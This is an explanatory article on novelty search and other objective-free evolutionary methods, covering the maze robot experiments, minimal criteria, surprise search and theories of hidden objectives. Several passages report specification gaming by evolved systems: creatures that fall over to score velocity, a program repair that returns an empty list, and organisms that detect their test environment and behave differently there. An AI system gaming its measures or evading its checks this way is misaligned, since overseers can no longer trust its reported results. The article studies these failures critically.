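# Does open-ended search without a fixed objective avoid or amplify collapse into trivial solutions?

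## Searching without a goal, and what counts as collapse

Objective-free search methods are computer searches that don't rank candidates by a fixed target score. An ordinary search for a walking robot scores every design by how far it walks and keeps the high scorers. An objective-free search keeps designs for other reasons, such as surviving in a simulated world or behaving unlike anything found earlier. The methods come mostly from evolutionary computation, which uses simulated evolution to solve engineering problems, and from artificial life, which builds digital worlds to study how living systems work. Researchers in both fields have long hoped for open-ended evolution, which would keep producing new and more complex forms. According to *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019), the artificial-life models of the time could not match the open-endedness of biology.

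Advocates of these methods argue that goals cause much of the trouble, because a search that accepts only higher scores can get stuck. Critics answer that a search without a goal can get stuck too, either by producing dull variations forever or by stopping altogether.

### Selection by score, and the creatures that fell over

An evolutionary algorithm works on a population of candidates, each with a genome, which is a data structure such as a list of numbers. The program copies some of the genomes, alters the copies at random (mutation) and tests the resulting candidates. It then chooses which candidates become parents of the next generation (selection). In most engineering work, this choice is based on a fitness function, a formula that gives each candidate a score, such as the distance a legged robot covers before it falls.

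Much depends on that formula. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collected 32 stories from researchers whose experiments had surprised them. In one, from 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures with bodies made of connected blocks and small neural networks for brains. He wanted them to move over land, so he set fitness to average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and they fell over. A tall body starts with a lot of potential energy, and falling converts it into speed. Some creatures somersaulted as they fell, which kept their speed up for longer.

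Sims's formula did not distinguish falling from walking, and mutation is much more likely to produce a tall stack of blocks that falls over than a coordinated gait. He fixed this by switching off each creature's joints and letting it settle until its centre of mass stopped sinking before he started measuring. After that, the runs produced creatures that shuffled, crawled and hopped. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* still includes a reel of "bloopers" from the project.

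Fixing a flawed scoring measure once is not always enough. Lehman and colleagues also describe how Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump, first scoring them by the greatest height of their centre of gravity. Some runs produced a motionless tower. He then switched to the height reached by the block that had started lowest, and scores on some runs rose almost tenfold. When he watched the creatures, he saw a long pole with a heavy head, which kicked off, toppled head first and swung its foot into the air without jumping. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) add 26 cases from across machine learning and argue that large pre-trained models have not solved the problem and can make it worse.

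Objective-free methods have to beat this baseline. Its record is mixed but not hopeless, since Sims did evolve walkers.

### Deception and stepping stones

The falling creatures' score measured the wrong thing. Even a score that measures the right thing can mislead if improving it leads away from the goal. Researchers call this deception. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) illustrates it with a finger trap, a woven toy tube that tightens around the fingers when they pull apart. Anyone who measures progress by the distance between the fingers will keep pulling and stay caught. To escape, they must first push their fingers together, which looks like a step backwards by that measure. That push is a stepping stone, an intermediate result that makes a later discovery reachable, whether or not it scores well itself.

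Novelty search rewards a candidate only for behaving differently from earlier ones. Stanley came to the idea by accident while using Picbreeder, a platform on which people breed pictures by choosing the parents of each generation. He started from something like an alien face, whose eyes slid down until they looked like wheels, and soon afterwards he had a picture of a car. Someone trying to breed a car would probably not have started from the face. This is thin evidence for novelty search, because it shows that a stepping stone can look nothing like the destination, but not that ignoring the destination is a good way to find stepping stones.

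A program that rewards difference needs a definition of difference. The experimenter supplies one by choosing a behaviour descriptor, the few numbers by which the search records what a candidate does. For a two-legged robot these might be the coordinates of the spot where it ends up. All the values the descriptor can take make up the behaviour space. It is usually far smaller than the space of genomes, because countless different genomes end up on the same spot. The search also keeps an archive of earlier candidates that were unusual when they appeared. Lehman and Stanley then compute the novelty of a new candidate x as its average distance from its k nearest neighbours in the archive and the current population:

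ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ is the nearest neighbour, μ₂ the next nearest, and so on, and the experimenter sets k by trial and error. Candidates in less crowded parts of the behaviour space get higher values. If a candidate's value passes a threshold, it joins the archive. Returning to behaviours already explored therefore earns a low value, which distinguishes novelty search from a random walk.

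### What still does the selecting

The label "objective-free" covers methods with little in common, and it helps to think of them as points on a scale.

The least directed search is random drift, in which candidates reproduce regardless of what they do. Experimenters use it as a control. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* describes a "neutral shadow model", a copy of an evolving system that resembles the original as closely as possible but without any selection. Even without selection, some outcomes are more common than others. *Meta-Diversity Search in Complex Systems, A Recipe for Artificial Open-Endedness?* (2023) points out that large regions of the input space often map to small regions of the outcome space, so random sampling keeps producing the same few results. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici found a very uneven mapping in a search that did have a goal. They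 evolved small robots to drive towards a light, and many robots got there by spinning. Genomes that produce spinning filled a huge part of the genetic space, while the textbook steering solution occupied a tiny part.

The next step up requires only that a candidate survive. In Tierra, an artificial world of self-copying programs, the programs compete for resources, and this competition determines which ones survive. Other experiments state the condition explicitly as a minimal criterion, a pass-or-fail test that a candidate must meet before it may reproduce. *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016) uses a world called Chromaria, where a creature has to find ground whose colours resemble its own body and plant itself there. Every creature that does this gets offspring. No score ranks the successful creatures, but a person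 still chose the criterion they have to meet.

Novelty search selects candidates using a behaviour descriptor and a distance measure. As with a fixed objective, a person chooses both, and Lehman and Stanley say that they must fit the task.

Quality-diversity methods reintroduce a score, but use it only to compare solutions within the same niche. *Quality Diversity* (2016) defines their task as dividing the behaviour space into niches and finding the best possible performer in each. MAP-Elites, the best-known example, does this with a grid of cells. A slow walker with an unusual gait therefore never competes with a fast walker of another type. These methods belong on the scale because no single score ranks the whole population, though one could fairly object that they run a goal-driven search many times over in small compartments.

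In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) gave a language model a list of the tasks that a learning agent could already do and asked which others people would find interesting to learn next. If the model labelled a task boring, the program multiplied that task's chance of selection by 0.001. A second measure favoured tasks on which the agent's success rate was changing. Selection therefore depended partly on learning progress and partly on the model's estimate of what people find interesting.

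### Four kinds of degenerate attractor

A degenerate attractor is a trivial, repetitive or measure-exploiting outcome that a search keeps reaching and seldom leaves. Attractors can be measured: *Stalling in Space* (2024) counts one wherever a search stalls for a set number of evaluations, a definition that works for any algorithm, including random search. The count depends on the threshold chosen, but in one test of CMA, a widely used evolutionary optimiser, with a population of six, several attractors remained even at 320 evaluations, or 53 generations. Degeneracy is harder to measure because a search also stalls when it has found the best possible answer, so someone has to judge that the outcome is poor or use a second measure.

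In the most familiar kind of collapse, the population converges on near-copies of one mediocre design. *On the potential for open-endedness in neural networks* (2018) traces this to competitive exclusion: when populations grow exponentially, the fittest type drives the share of every other type towards zero. An experimenter can look for a fall in diversity using Shannon entropy, as Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues do in *The MODES Toolbox*. The formula is −Σ p·log₂ p, where p is each type's share of the lineages that last. Entropy is zero when one type remains and grows as more types share the population more evenly. Low entropy does not prove that the surviving type is poor, so the experimenter also has to restart the search from other points and see whether any run does better.

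That test cannot detect endless trivial variation, because diversity stays high. Zhang and colleagues imagine an agent that rearranges silverware forever, where each arrangement is new and learnable but not worth learning. To test for this problem, they used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, and mixed its 15 worthwhile tasks with 90 dull ones, such as collecting two pieces of wood, then three, and so on up to ten.

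Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, give a mathematical version. They study bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, and define the "bit-equivalent" of a reward as the least information about the environment that an agent needs to earn it. With infinitely many options whose payoffs are independent draws from one distribution, some agents can gather unlimited information. But the average bit-equivalent of what they earn after T steps never exceeds log T, so almost everything they learn is useless for doing better. To detect trivial variation, then, an experimenter needs a measure that the search does not reward, such as skill on separate tasks. A shadow run also helps, because if drift yields as much novelty as the real search, selection is not adding to it.

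Sims's falling creatures belong to a third kind, in which the search exploits noise, bugs or the measure itself. Lehman and colleagues report another case from automated program repair, where the search "fixed" a faulty sorting program by making it return an empty list, which the tests scored as sorted. Dropping the goal does not remove this risk, because a novelty score is also a measure and random noise is always new.

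Researchers can detect exploitation by changing something that should not affect the result. Nick Cheney's simulated soft robots evolved to be only a few cells in size because the simulator used coarser time steps for small bodies. The coarse steps let the robots sink into the ground, and when the physics engine pushed them back out, they gained energy they had not generated. A finer time step would expose this gait. A test can fail, however, if its conditions are fixed. Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving faster replication, so he measured every mutant in a separate test environment and deleted the fast ones. He kept the inputs in that environment constant, and organisms soon evolved that halted on those inputs and replicated quickly everywhere else.

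Artificial-life researchers complain that their own worlds stagnate after early progress. Lehman and Stanley observe that Tierra and systems like it all struggle to keep producing novelty. Apparent progress may also be illusory. Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, measured the organisms in one Tierra run and found that they grew larger but did not become more complex. A system that evolves its problems along with its solutions can stall in two ways, according to *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019). The problems may stop becoming more complex, or the solutions may get stuck on problems that are solvable.

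Detecting stagnation takes long runs and careful choices about what to count. Dolson and colleagues ignore any type whose descendants die out within a chosen number of generations, which removes most failed mutants. They then count the types that were absent at the previous check and, separately, the types that have never appeared before. The second count is zero for a population that only cycles through old forms, even though the first is not. Evolutionary activity statistics, an older family of measures, give types higher scores for persisting longer than drift would allow, so a single type that never changes can push the average up indefinitely. Dolson and colleagues advise against judging by eye whether a curve has flattened, and prefer to fit mathematical models to the data and check whether the best-fitting one has a ceiling.

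One kind of collapse can follow another within a single run. Soros and colleagues ran Chromaria ten times with no minimal criterion, so every creature had offspring regardless of what it did. The worlds were chaotic at first, and the creatures' colours spread across all 216 bins used to classify them. Then planting died out, and all ten worlds stopped changing.

### Compared with what?

Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024), in *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution*, report considerable consensus on the hallmarks of open-ended evolution, the opposite of collapse. The main ones are a continuing supply of adaptive novelty and continuing growth in complexity. Researchers agree less about what produces them, and *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) finds no full consensus even on a definition.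 We cannot use these hallmarks to determine whether dropping the goal avoids or amplifies collapse, because that comparison has no meaning until we specify a rival search, a behaviour space and a kind of collapse.

If Sims had used novelty search and described each creature by where it ended up, toppling would have counted as new at first. Once the archive covered the places a toppling body can reach, more topples would have scored almost nothing, and creatures that travelled further would have had the advantage. Lehman and Stanley similarly argue that once the search has found a few ways for a two-legged robot to fall, the robot can do something new only by not falling immediately. Compared with Sims's velocity score, novelty search therefore avoids convergence on falling.

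If the descriptor instead records the position of every block at every moment, there are vastly more distinguishable ways to fall, and the same algorithm could spend its whole budget on them, replacing convergence with endless trivial variation. A bug that threw creatures into the air would score well on velocity, and also on novelty because nothing else in the archive moves like that. Real experiments show a similar dependence on the space. Soros and colleagues recall that novelty search did well when robots were shut inside a maze and poorly when they could wander out of it.

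## Novelty search in robot mazes: out of dead ends, lost in open space

Robot mazes were the first test of novelty search and are now the standard one. In *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, Lehman and Stanley (2008) wanted a task where deception was easy to see. The obvious way to score a maze robot is by how close it finishes to the goal. But a robot that follows a dead end towards the goal and stops just short of it scores well, even though it can't reach the goal that way.

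The simulated robot has six rangefinders, which measure the distance to the nearest wall in six directions, and four radar sensors, which show roughly where the goal is. A neural network converts these ten readings into a turning command and a speed command. The search is therefore for a network that can drive the robot through the maze, rather than for a path on a map. The networks evolve under NEAT, an algorithm that starts with small networks and adds neurons and connections through mutation, so simple behaviours tend to appear before complicated ones.

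Early in a run, many robots drive into a wall and stop. A goal score favours those that stop at the wall nearest the goal. Novelty search favours those that hit a wall no robot has hit before, but, as with the two-legged robots that fall, these easy kinds of novelty run out. Lehman and Stanley raised the objection that there may be endless new things to do, and that the search may meander among them forever. They answered that most tasks limit what a robot can do. A maze robot, for example, has only two controls and finishes every trial at some spot on the floor.

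### From end points to offspring

Each trial lasts a fixed time, after which the program records the robot's final coordinates as its behaviour descriptor. The robot's novelty is the average distance from its end point to the 15 nearest others. The novelty needed to join the archive rises when many robots have recently joined and falls when none have. The most novel robots become parents. The program also checks whether any robot has reached the goal, but uses this only to determine when to stop.

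For a small example, suppose that robots can end only at points along a line, that k is 2, and that the stored end points are 0, 1 and 2. A robot that ends at 1.5 has neighbours at 1 and 2, each 0.5 away, so it scores 0.5. A robot that ends at 10, in empty space, has its nearest neighbours at 2 and 1. The distances are 8 and 9, and it scores 8.5. With a threshold of 6, only the second robot joins the archive. The next robot to end at 10 then has neighbours at distances 0 and 8 and scores 4, and a third scores nothing. (In the maze runs, Lehman and Stanley squared the distances, which makes the gap much wider: the first two robots would score 0.25 and 72.5.)

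How high a robot can score depends largely on whether the line has an end. If there is a wall at 3, a robot can score at most 1.5 against the original three points, by stopping at the wall. Without a wall, a robot that reaches 19 after the first visit to 10 scores 13, and the next one can score more by going further.

The archive has to keep changing for novelty search to work, according to *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020). New entries crowd the areas the population has just explored, so novelty falls there and the population moves away. With a frozen archive, the emptiest spot would stay the best spot, and novelty would become a fixed target. The rule for filling the archive seems to matter less. In *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms*, Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2015) found that across six mazes, adding robots to the archive at random worked better than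 adding the most novel ones. Using no archive also did well if k was small. A k of 15 was a reasonable choice throughout.

### Out of the dead ends

Lehman and Stanley ran three versions of the search in two enclosed mazes, with 40 runs of each version per maze and up to 250,000 trials per run. The versions used the same NEAT settings and differed only in whether they scored a robot by closeness to the goal, by novelty, or by a random number.

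In the medium maze, novelty search and goal-driven search succeeded in every run, taking 18,274 and 56,334 trials on average. Random selection succeeded in 21 runs. The hard maze has a more tempting dead end, and a robot has to pass through areas much further from the goal before it can reach it. Novelty search solved this maze in 39 of 40 runs, taking 35,109 trials on average. Goal-driven search solved it in 3 runs (4 according to a later passage in the same paper), and random selection in 4. Measuring closeness to the goal therefore helped no more in this maze than ignoring what the robots did, which is the strongest evidence here against the goal score. The robots' plotted end points show why, since they cluster around the dead ends in goal-driven runs but spread more evenly through the maze in novelty runs.

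Novelty search also found smaller networks. Its solutions to the medium maze averaged about 25 connections, compared with 67 for goal-driven search. This may be because a population stuck in a dead end keeps adding neurons and connections, though Lehman and Stanley instead say that novelty search climbs "the ladder of complexity" more efficiently.

Other researchers have repeated the result. Jean-Baptiste Mouret obtained it without NEAT, using networks that started with random structures. Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis (2017), in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence*, ran novelty search 100 times in the same hard maze, with a limit of only 75,000 trials per run, and 93 of the runs solved it.

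A person designed that maze to be deceptive, so it may not be representative of most problems. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, also report an advantage for novelty search in a wide variety of randomly generated mazes. Gravina and colleagues found a much smaller advantage in a similar test with 60 generated mazes and 50 runs in each. Novelty search succeeded more often than goal-driven search in 40% of the mazes and less often in 15%, and the two tied in the rest.

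For their second task, walking, Lehman and Stanley simulated a two-legged robot with six powered joint movements and only two sensors, which registered whether each foot was touching the ground. The robot could not sense its tilt or joint angles. Each trial ended after 15 simulated seconds or when the robot fell. The goal score was the squared distance travelled, and the descriptor was the position of the robot's centre of mass, sampled once a second.

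Across 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search averaged 4.04 metres, against 2.88 for goal-driven search. The longest walks were 13.7 and 6.8 metres respectively. More than 40% of the goal-driven runs settled on robots that took fewer than four steps, much like Sims's toppling creatures, while novelty search found a rhythmic gait in 80% of its runs. Four metres in 15 seconds is still poor walking, however. Lehman and Stanley accept that novelty search does not reward improving a solution once it has been found, and they suggest tuning its best results with an ordinary goal-driven search.

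The way the program recorded falls probably helped. When a robot fell, the trial ended and the program filled the rest of the descriptor with the place where it had fallen, so a robot could not raise its novelty score by thrashing on the ground in a new way. Falls could differ in little more than where and when they happened, so the search could run out of new ones.

### Two walls fewer

In the hard maze, the argument that a task limits behaviour depends on the outer wall. Lehman and Stanley tested this by removing two walls, so that a robot could drive out onto an empty plain. They ran each method 100 times. Novelty search solved the maze 5 times and goal-driven search twice, a difference small enough to be chance.

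Novelty search struggles in open space mostly because the space has no boundary. A robot that leaves the maze and drives straight ahead finishes far from all the others, so it earns a high novelty score. A small mutation to its steering sends its offspring to a different spot, also far from the others, which scores highly too. None of these robots needs to react to a wall, so their scores show only that they went somewhere new. Inside the maze, the unvisited spots lie around corners, and a robot can reach them only if its network makes some use of its rangefinders, so a high score there is a sign that the network has learned something about mazes.

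In the open maze, novelty search produced endless trivial variation. It still did no worse than objective-based search, but it lost almost all of the advantage it had in the closed maze. Lehman and Stanley report no runs with random selection in the open maze, so we can't tell whether rewarding novelty there worked any better than random drift.

They also note that an outer wall only postpones the problem. After a robot has reached the goal, novelty search can keep producing networks, perhaps increasingly complex ones, that finish at slightly different points in the maze, and a human observer would find each of them underwhelming. They also expect trouble in tasks such as pattern classification, where nothing like walls or gravity limits what a candidate can do. The limitation soon became widely known in the field. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive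 Evolution* (2012) states that novelty search "becomes lost in unrestricted domains" and proposes combining it with human judgement.

### Which differences the descriptor records

Enlarging the behaviour space does not always hurt novelty search. Lehman and Stanley went back to the enclosed hard maze and recorded the robot's position up to 200 times per trial instead of once at the end. With 200 samples, the descriptor had 400 numbers, and two robots that finished in the same corner by different routes counted as different. Novelty search still solved the maze consistently, with no significant loss of speed.

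Their explanation relies on NEAT, which reaches large networks late. A robot needs a fairly large network to follow a long, erratic path, so the search tries the simpler behaviours first, and one of them solves the maze. The walls must also have helped, since each of the 200 positions has to lie inside the maze and close to the one before.

They then made the descriptor coarser by laying a grid over the maze and treating all robots that finished in the same square as identical. They tried 24 grids, from two squares by two up to more than 16 million by 16 million, with 40 runs on each. Only the two coarsest grids noticeably hurt performance. The search did worst with the four-by-four grid, taking 117,107 trials on average, about three times as many as usual, but that was still far better than goal-driven search, which hardly ever solved this maze. A coarse grid works because it merges only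 places that are close together. When a robot first finishes in a new square, the search still counts it as new and builds on it.

Success fell much further in a third test, to 11 runs in 40. Lehman and Stanley used the goal score itself as the descriptor, so a robot was novel if its distance from the goal differed from that of earlier robots. Under this descriptor, all points on a circle around the goal count as the same place. A robot on the right route is a stepping stone to the goal, but it can score low on novelty if an earlier robot got stuck in a dead end at the same distance from the goal, on the other side of a wall.

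So the number of dimensions is a poor guide to whether a descriptor will work. In one swarm experiment, adding just two numbers to the descriptor caused problems. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013), in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, gave a group of robots a single charging station, which they had to take turns using to survive. The first descriptor had two entries, the number of robots alive at the end and the average energy of the living ones. The second added the robots' average speed and average distance from the station.

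With the short descriptor, novelty search regularly found swarms in which four or five robots survived. With the longer one, its scores were significantly lower, and at most one robot survived in almost every region of behaviour space it explored. Speed and distance are easy to vary, even in a swarm whose robots are dying. A robot's position, recorded 200 times in a walled maze, is harder to vary while failing, which is probably why the 400-number descriptor used there did less harm than the four-number descriptor used here.

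Of the 30 goal-driven runs in the same experiment, ten came close to the maximum score, but another ten never produced a workable swarm. In some of the failed runs, the first robot to find the station stayed on it while the others ran out of energy. In others, all the robots kept almost still from the start, which saved energy and so earned a slightly better score but kept them from finding the station. Novelty search with the short descriptor avoided both failures.

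That descriptor was close to the goal score, though, since it recorded survivors and energy. It worked here, while the goal score failed as a descriptor in the maze. This is presumably because swarms with the same number of survivors and the same energy are alike in ways that matter for the task, while robots at the same distance from a goal may not be. However, the most interesting strategy, in which a robot charges up and then waits nearby almost motionless, appeared less often with the short descriptor, because the search could not distinguish a slow robot from a fast one. Choosing the descriptor brings back much of the task knowledge that novelty search was supposed to do without, and researchers have since analyzed mathematically whether that amounts to a hidden objective.

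### A pass mark for novelty

An experimenter who cannot limit the behaviour space can prevent candidates that end up in its useless parts from reproducing. Lehman and Stanley proposed this method in 2010 and called it minimal criteria novelty search. It favours the most novel candidates among those that meet a minimal criterion. In the open maze, for instance, the criterion might be that a robot finishes inside the maze. Robots that finish on the plain would then have no offspring, however unusual their end points.

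*Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction*, which introduced the method, bases it on a view of natural evolution as a process that finds many ways to do the same thing. All successful organisms survive and reproduce, but they do so in enormously different ways. In Lehman and Stanley's tests on two maze navigation tasks, the method found solutions more consistently than plain novelty search or goal-driven search. This evidence is favourable but narrow, because the same people designed the method, chose the mazes and picked the criteria.

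Gomes and colleagues list three difficulties in choosing the criterion, all of which Lehman and Stanley had acknowledged. First, the experimenter needs to know the task well, because a badly chosen criterion can rule out whole classes of solutions. Second, if no candidate in the first population passes, the search is effectively random, and the experimenter may have to start from a seed, a genome that an earlier search evolved specifically to pass. Third, if the criterion is too strict, most mutants of a passing candidate will fail it, which wastes the trials used to test them.

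They developed a progressive variant in reply, which needs no hand-written criterion and no seed. It uses the goal score as the test, with a pass mark that starts at the lowest possible score, so that every candidate passes at first. After each generation, the program looks up a chosen percentile of the population's scores, v, and moves the pass mark m part of the way towards it:

new m = old m + max(0, S · (v − old m))

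In the swarm experiment, v was the median score and S was 0.25. If the mark is 0.20 and the median is 0.40, the mark rises to 0.25. If the median then drops to 0.10, the mark stays at 0.25 because it can never fall. A candidate below the mark scores zero, and one above it keeps its full novelty score.

With the longer swarm descriptor, the progressive variant did significantly better than plain novelty search. It found the same broad range of behaviours but spent less time on swarms that died. With the short descriptor, there was little to improve, and the two methods scored about the same.

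The progressive variant did worse in mazes, where the 2015 study by Gomes and colleagues found it "generally ineffective". It beat plain novelty search in the two least deceptive mazes but lost to it in the highly deceptive ones. Gomes and colleagues attribute this to deception. In a deceptive maze, robots on the right route are for a while further from the goal than robots in the dead end, so the rising pass mark cuts off the robots on the right route first. The variant limits pointless wandering by bringing back the goal score, but this also means the search can get stuck in dead ends again.

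Two simpler mixtures did best in that study. One added the novelty score and the goal score with equal weights. The other used a multi-objective algorithm, which prefers a robot that no other robot beats on both scores. A robot far from the goal can survive this kind of selection if it is unusual enough, whereas under a pass mark its novelty would not count. The multi-objective version also explored the mazes almost as evenly as plain novelty search did. The six mazes included a hard case for novelty, an open maze in which 99.5% of the reachable space was irrelevant to the task. The weighted sum offered little benefit over novelty alone when novelty counted for three quarters of the total instead of half.

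Outside mazes, the case for a minimal criterion depends on what the experimenter wants. *Say "Sul Sul!" to SimSim, A Sims-Inspired Platform for Sandbox Game AI* (2020) describes an attempt to evolve houses for a life-simulation game. Without a criterion, the population's average quality dropped after the first generation and stayed low, at 0.033. When houses had to score at least 0.1 or 0.2, the average rose slowly until it began to level off around the 500th generation. The best house was about equally good with no criterion (0.564), a minimum of 0.1 (0.574) or a minimum of 0.2 (0.568), and the search without a criterion found more novel houses. The criterion removed many bad houses but did little to improve the best one, so it would be of little use to someone looking for a single solution.

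Later work extended the pass-or-fail idea, notably in minimal criterion coevolution, where problems and solutions evolve together and each must pass a test defined by the other.

### Surprise in place of novelty

Gravina and colleagues' surprise search measures how far a robot ends up from where the program predicted robots would end up, instead of from where earlier robots did end up. They explain the distinction with a card game. If every card so far has been new, another new card is novel but expected, while a repeated card is a surprise.

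In the maze, the program groups each generation's end points into clusters and tracks the centre of each cluster across generations. It predicts each centre's next position by extending a straight line through the last two positions by one step. A robot's surprise score is its average distance to the nearest n predicted points, with n set to 1 or 2. Suppose again that robots can end only along a line. If a cluster was centred on 3 two generations ago and on 5 in the last one, the program predicts 7. If that is the only prediction, a robot that ends at 7 scores 0, and a robot that goes back to 3 scores 4. Novelty search would give the second robot a very low score, because the archive already covers the area around 3.

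Gravina and colleagues added two mazes harder than Lehman and Stanley's, with longer routes and more dead ends. They also tested a control version that measured distance from the current clusters and made no prediction. The table gives the number of successful runs out of 100.

| Maze | Shortest route | Surprise search | Novelty search | Control without prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 360 units | 99 | 93 | 61 or 62 |
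| Very hard | 442 units | 99 | 85 | 88 |
| Extremely hard | 552 units | 67 | 48 | 39 |

Goal-driven search never solved either of the two new mazes. Surprise search was also faster than novelty search in these mazes, taking about 76,000 trials against 116,000 in the very hard maze. Its performance collapsed when random points replaced its predictions, so surprise search is not just random search. Novelty search became less reliable as the mazes grew harder. It failed in more than half of its runs in the last maze, which was fully enclosed, so walls evidently don't guarantee success.

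Part of the gap may come from tuning. For each of these mazes, Gravina and colleagues picked the best of six settings for novelty search and the best of about two dozen for surprise search. The 60 generated mazes are a fairer test because they fixed both methods' settings in advance. Surprise search succeeded more often than novelty search in 40% of those mazes and less often in 8%.

Gravina and colleagues suspect that surprise search's advantage comes from backtracking. Novelty search penalises returning to areas already explored, but an area that was a dead end for a small network may be a useful starting point for a larger one. Surprise search did evolve much larger networks, averaging 158 connections in the extremely hard maze against 42 for novelty search. This fits the backtracking explanation but does not establish it, and Gravina and colleagues leave the question to later experiments.

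All the mazes in these runs had outer walls, so the runs don't show how surprise search would do in open space. The scoring rule gives no particular reason to expect it to do well there. If a cluster of escaped robots moves from 10 to 20, the program predicts 30, and a robot that drives on to 50 scores 20 without having learned anything about walls.

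## Whether novelty search has a hidden objective

Novelty search maximises a novelty score, and *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) defines this as the goal of pure novelty search. Advocates call the search divergent, meaning that it keeps moving on to new behaviours and never settles. *On the benefits of divergent search for evolved representations*, however, attributes this divergence to the lack of an explicit objective.

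That definition doesn't fully settle the question, because the scores keep changing. Whether novelty search has a hidden objective depends on where the search ends up after hundreds of generations. Researchers have proposed two end states: an even spread of samples over the behaviour space, and an archive of well-spaced points.

### An even spread of samples

Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019) assert in *Novelty Search* that, in the long run, novelty search behaves like uniform random search in the behaviour space, so regions of equal size get equal shares of the candidates. The population keeps leaving crowded regions for emptier ones, which evens out the visits.

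Picking genomes at random favours whatever behaviour most genomes produce, such as the spinning of Watson and Ficici's robots, so it does not have this effect. A uniform search of the behaviour space would sample spinning only in proportion to the share of that space it takes up. No program can sample behaviours evenly in a direct way, because it can choose only genomes, and their behaviours are not known in advance. If the claim is right, novelty search achieves even sampling indirectly.

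The claim also explains why outer walls made a difference in the maze experiments. Suppose an enclosed maze has 100 equal squares, one of which contains the goal. Once the search samples the squares evenly, it needs 100 more trials on average to hit the goal. With 10,000 squares, it needs 10,000. Without outer walls, the area is unlimited and no uniform distribution over it exists, so the claim cannot apply.

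The space must be bounded, mutation must be able to move the population from any region to any other, and the program must keep updating the archive or population against which it measures novelty. The distance measure matters too. *BR-NS* (2021) criticises the usual assumption that behaviours lie in Euclidean space, where distance is the length of a straight line. Two spots on either side of a maze wall are close by that measure, even if a robot needs a long detour to get from one to the other. A claim about the long run also doesn't guarantee anything about a search that stops after 250,000 trials.

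Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx checked their model against a classical novelty search experiment. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) still calls uniform sampling a hypothesis, which seems fair.

Bowman and Grindrod (2022), in *Desperately Searching for Something*, object that a search with a memory should do better than uniform sampling. Independent random draws from 100 squares take about 519 trials on average to hit every square, because later draws mostly repeat earlier ones. A search that remembered its visits and could choose which square to visit next would need 100. Novelty search has a memory, but it can't choose the next square because it can only mutate genomes and test where they land.

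### An archive that fills up

Wiegand (2020), in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, looks for the objective in the archive instead of in single candidates. No candidate has a lasting target, but the archive does, he argues: it should cover as much of the space as possible while its points stay far apart. He borrows three definitions from the theory of nearest-neighbour methods. A set of points A is

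- an ε-cover if every point in the space lies less than ε from some point of A;
- an ε-packing if any two different points of A lie more than 2ε apart;
- an ε-net if it is both an ε-cover and an (ε/2)-packing.

The first two properties, covering and packing, are each easy to satisfy alone. Points scattered everywhere cover the space well, and a single point is a packing because no other point is too close to it. A net satisfies both, since its points are more than ε apart but leave no gap wide enough for another.

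The rule for joining the archive builds such a net automatically. Suppose the program compares each candidate with its single nearest neighbour in the archive and admits it only if the distance exceeds a fixed threshold t. Any two archive points are then more than t apart, which makes the archive a (t/2)-packing. Once the archive is full, meaning that no possible candidate can be admitted, every point in the space is within t of it, so the archive is also a t-cover (leaving aside points at a distance of exactly t) and therefore a t-net.

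On the interval from 0 to 1 with a threshold of 0.1, an archive of n points has n − 1 gaps, each longer than 0.1, which together cannot exceed 1. So n − 1 must be less than 10, and at most 10 points fit. If the rule also admits candidates at a distance of exactly 0.1, the limit is 11, with points at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Under the strict rule, admission can stop at only five points, because 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 block every other candidate. The order in which candidates arrive determines whether the archive ends up with five points or ten, but once no more candidates can be admitted, it never changes, however long the population keeps mutating.

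Bowman and Grindrod filled a larger space this way. Their candidates were strings of 16 binary digits, and each new string had to differ from every string in the archive in at least four places. The archive ended with 478 of the 65,536 possible strings, and the last few were the hardest to find.

Lehman and Stanley's version of novelty search would not freeze like this, because it lowers the threshold for joining the archive when no robot has joined for a while. Lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01, for example, makes room for 100 points on the interval from 0 to 1 instead of 20. The archive keeps growing, but the differences it records get smaller and smaller, so the search produces endless trivial variations instead of stagnating.

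Bowman and Grindrod point out that averaging over several neighbours also weakens the argument, because it can let near-copies into the archive. Suppose the archive has points at 0, 1 and 2, and a candidate joins if its average distance to its three nearest neighbours is above 0.45. A candidate at 0.1 has distances of 0.1, 0.9 and 1.9, which average 0.97, so it joins despite being almost identical to the first point.

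Some designers now state coverage as the goal from the start. *BEACON* (2024), a novelty search method based on Bayesian optimisation, is designed to choose trials whose outcomes cover as much of the attainable behaviour space as possible.

### Wiegand's test in open space

The argument about nets applies only to bounded spaces, since an endless line always has room for another point. Wiegand makes the stronger claim that simple forms of novelty search can converge even in unbounded spaces. He first reported this for a version that had no separate population and took parents directly from the archive. In his second experiment, he added a population to see whether the search would still converge.

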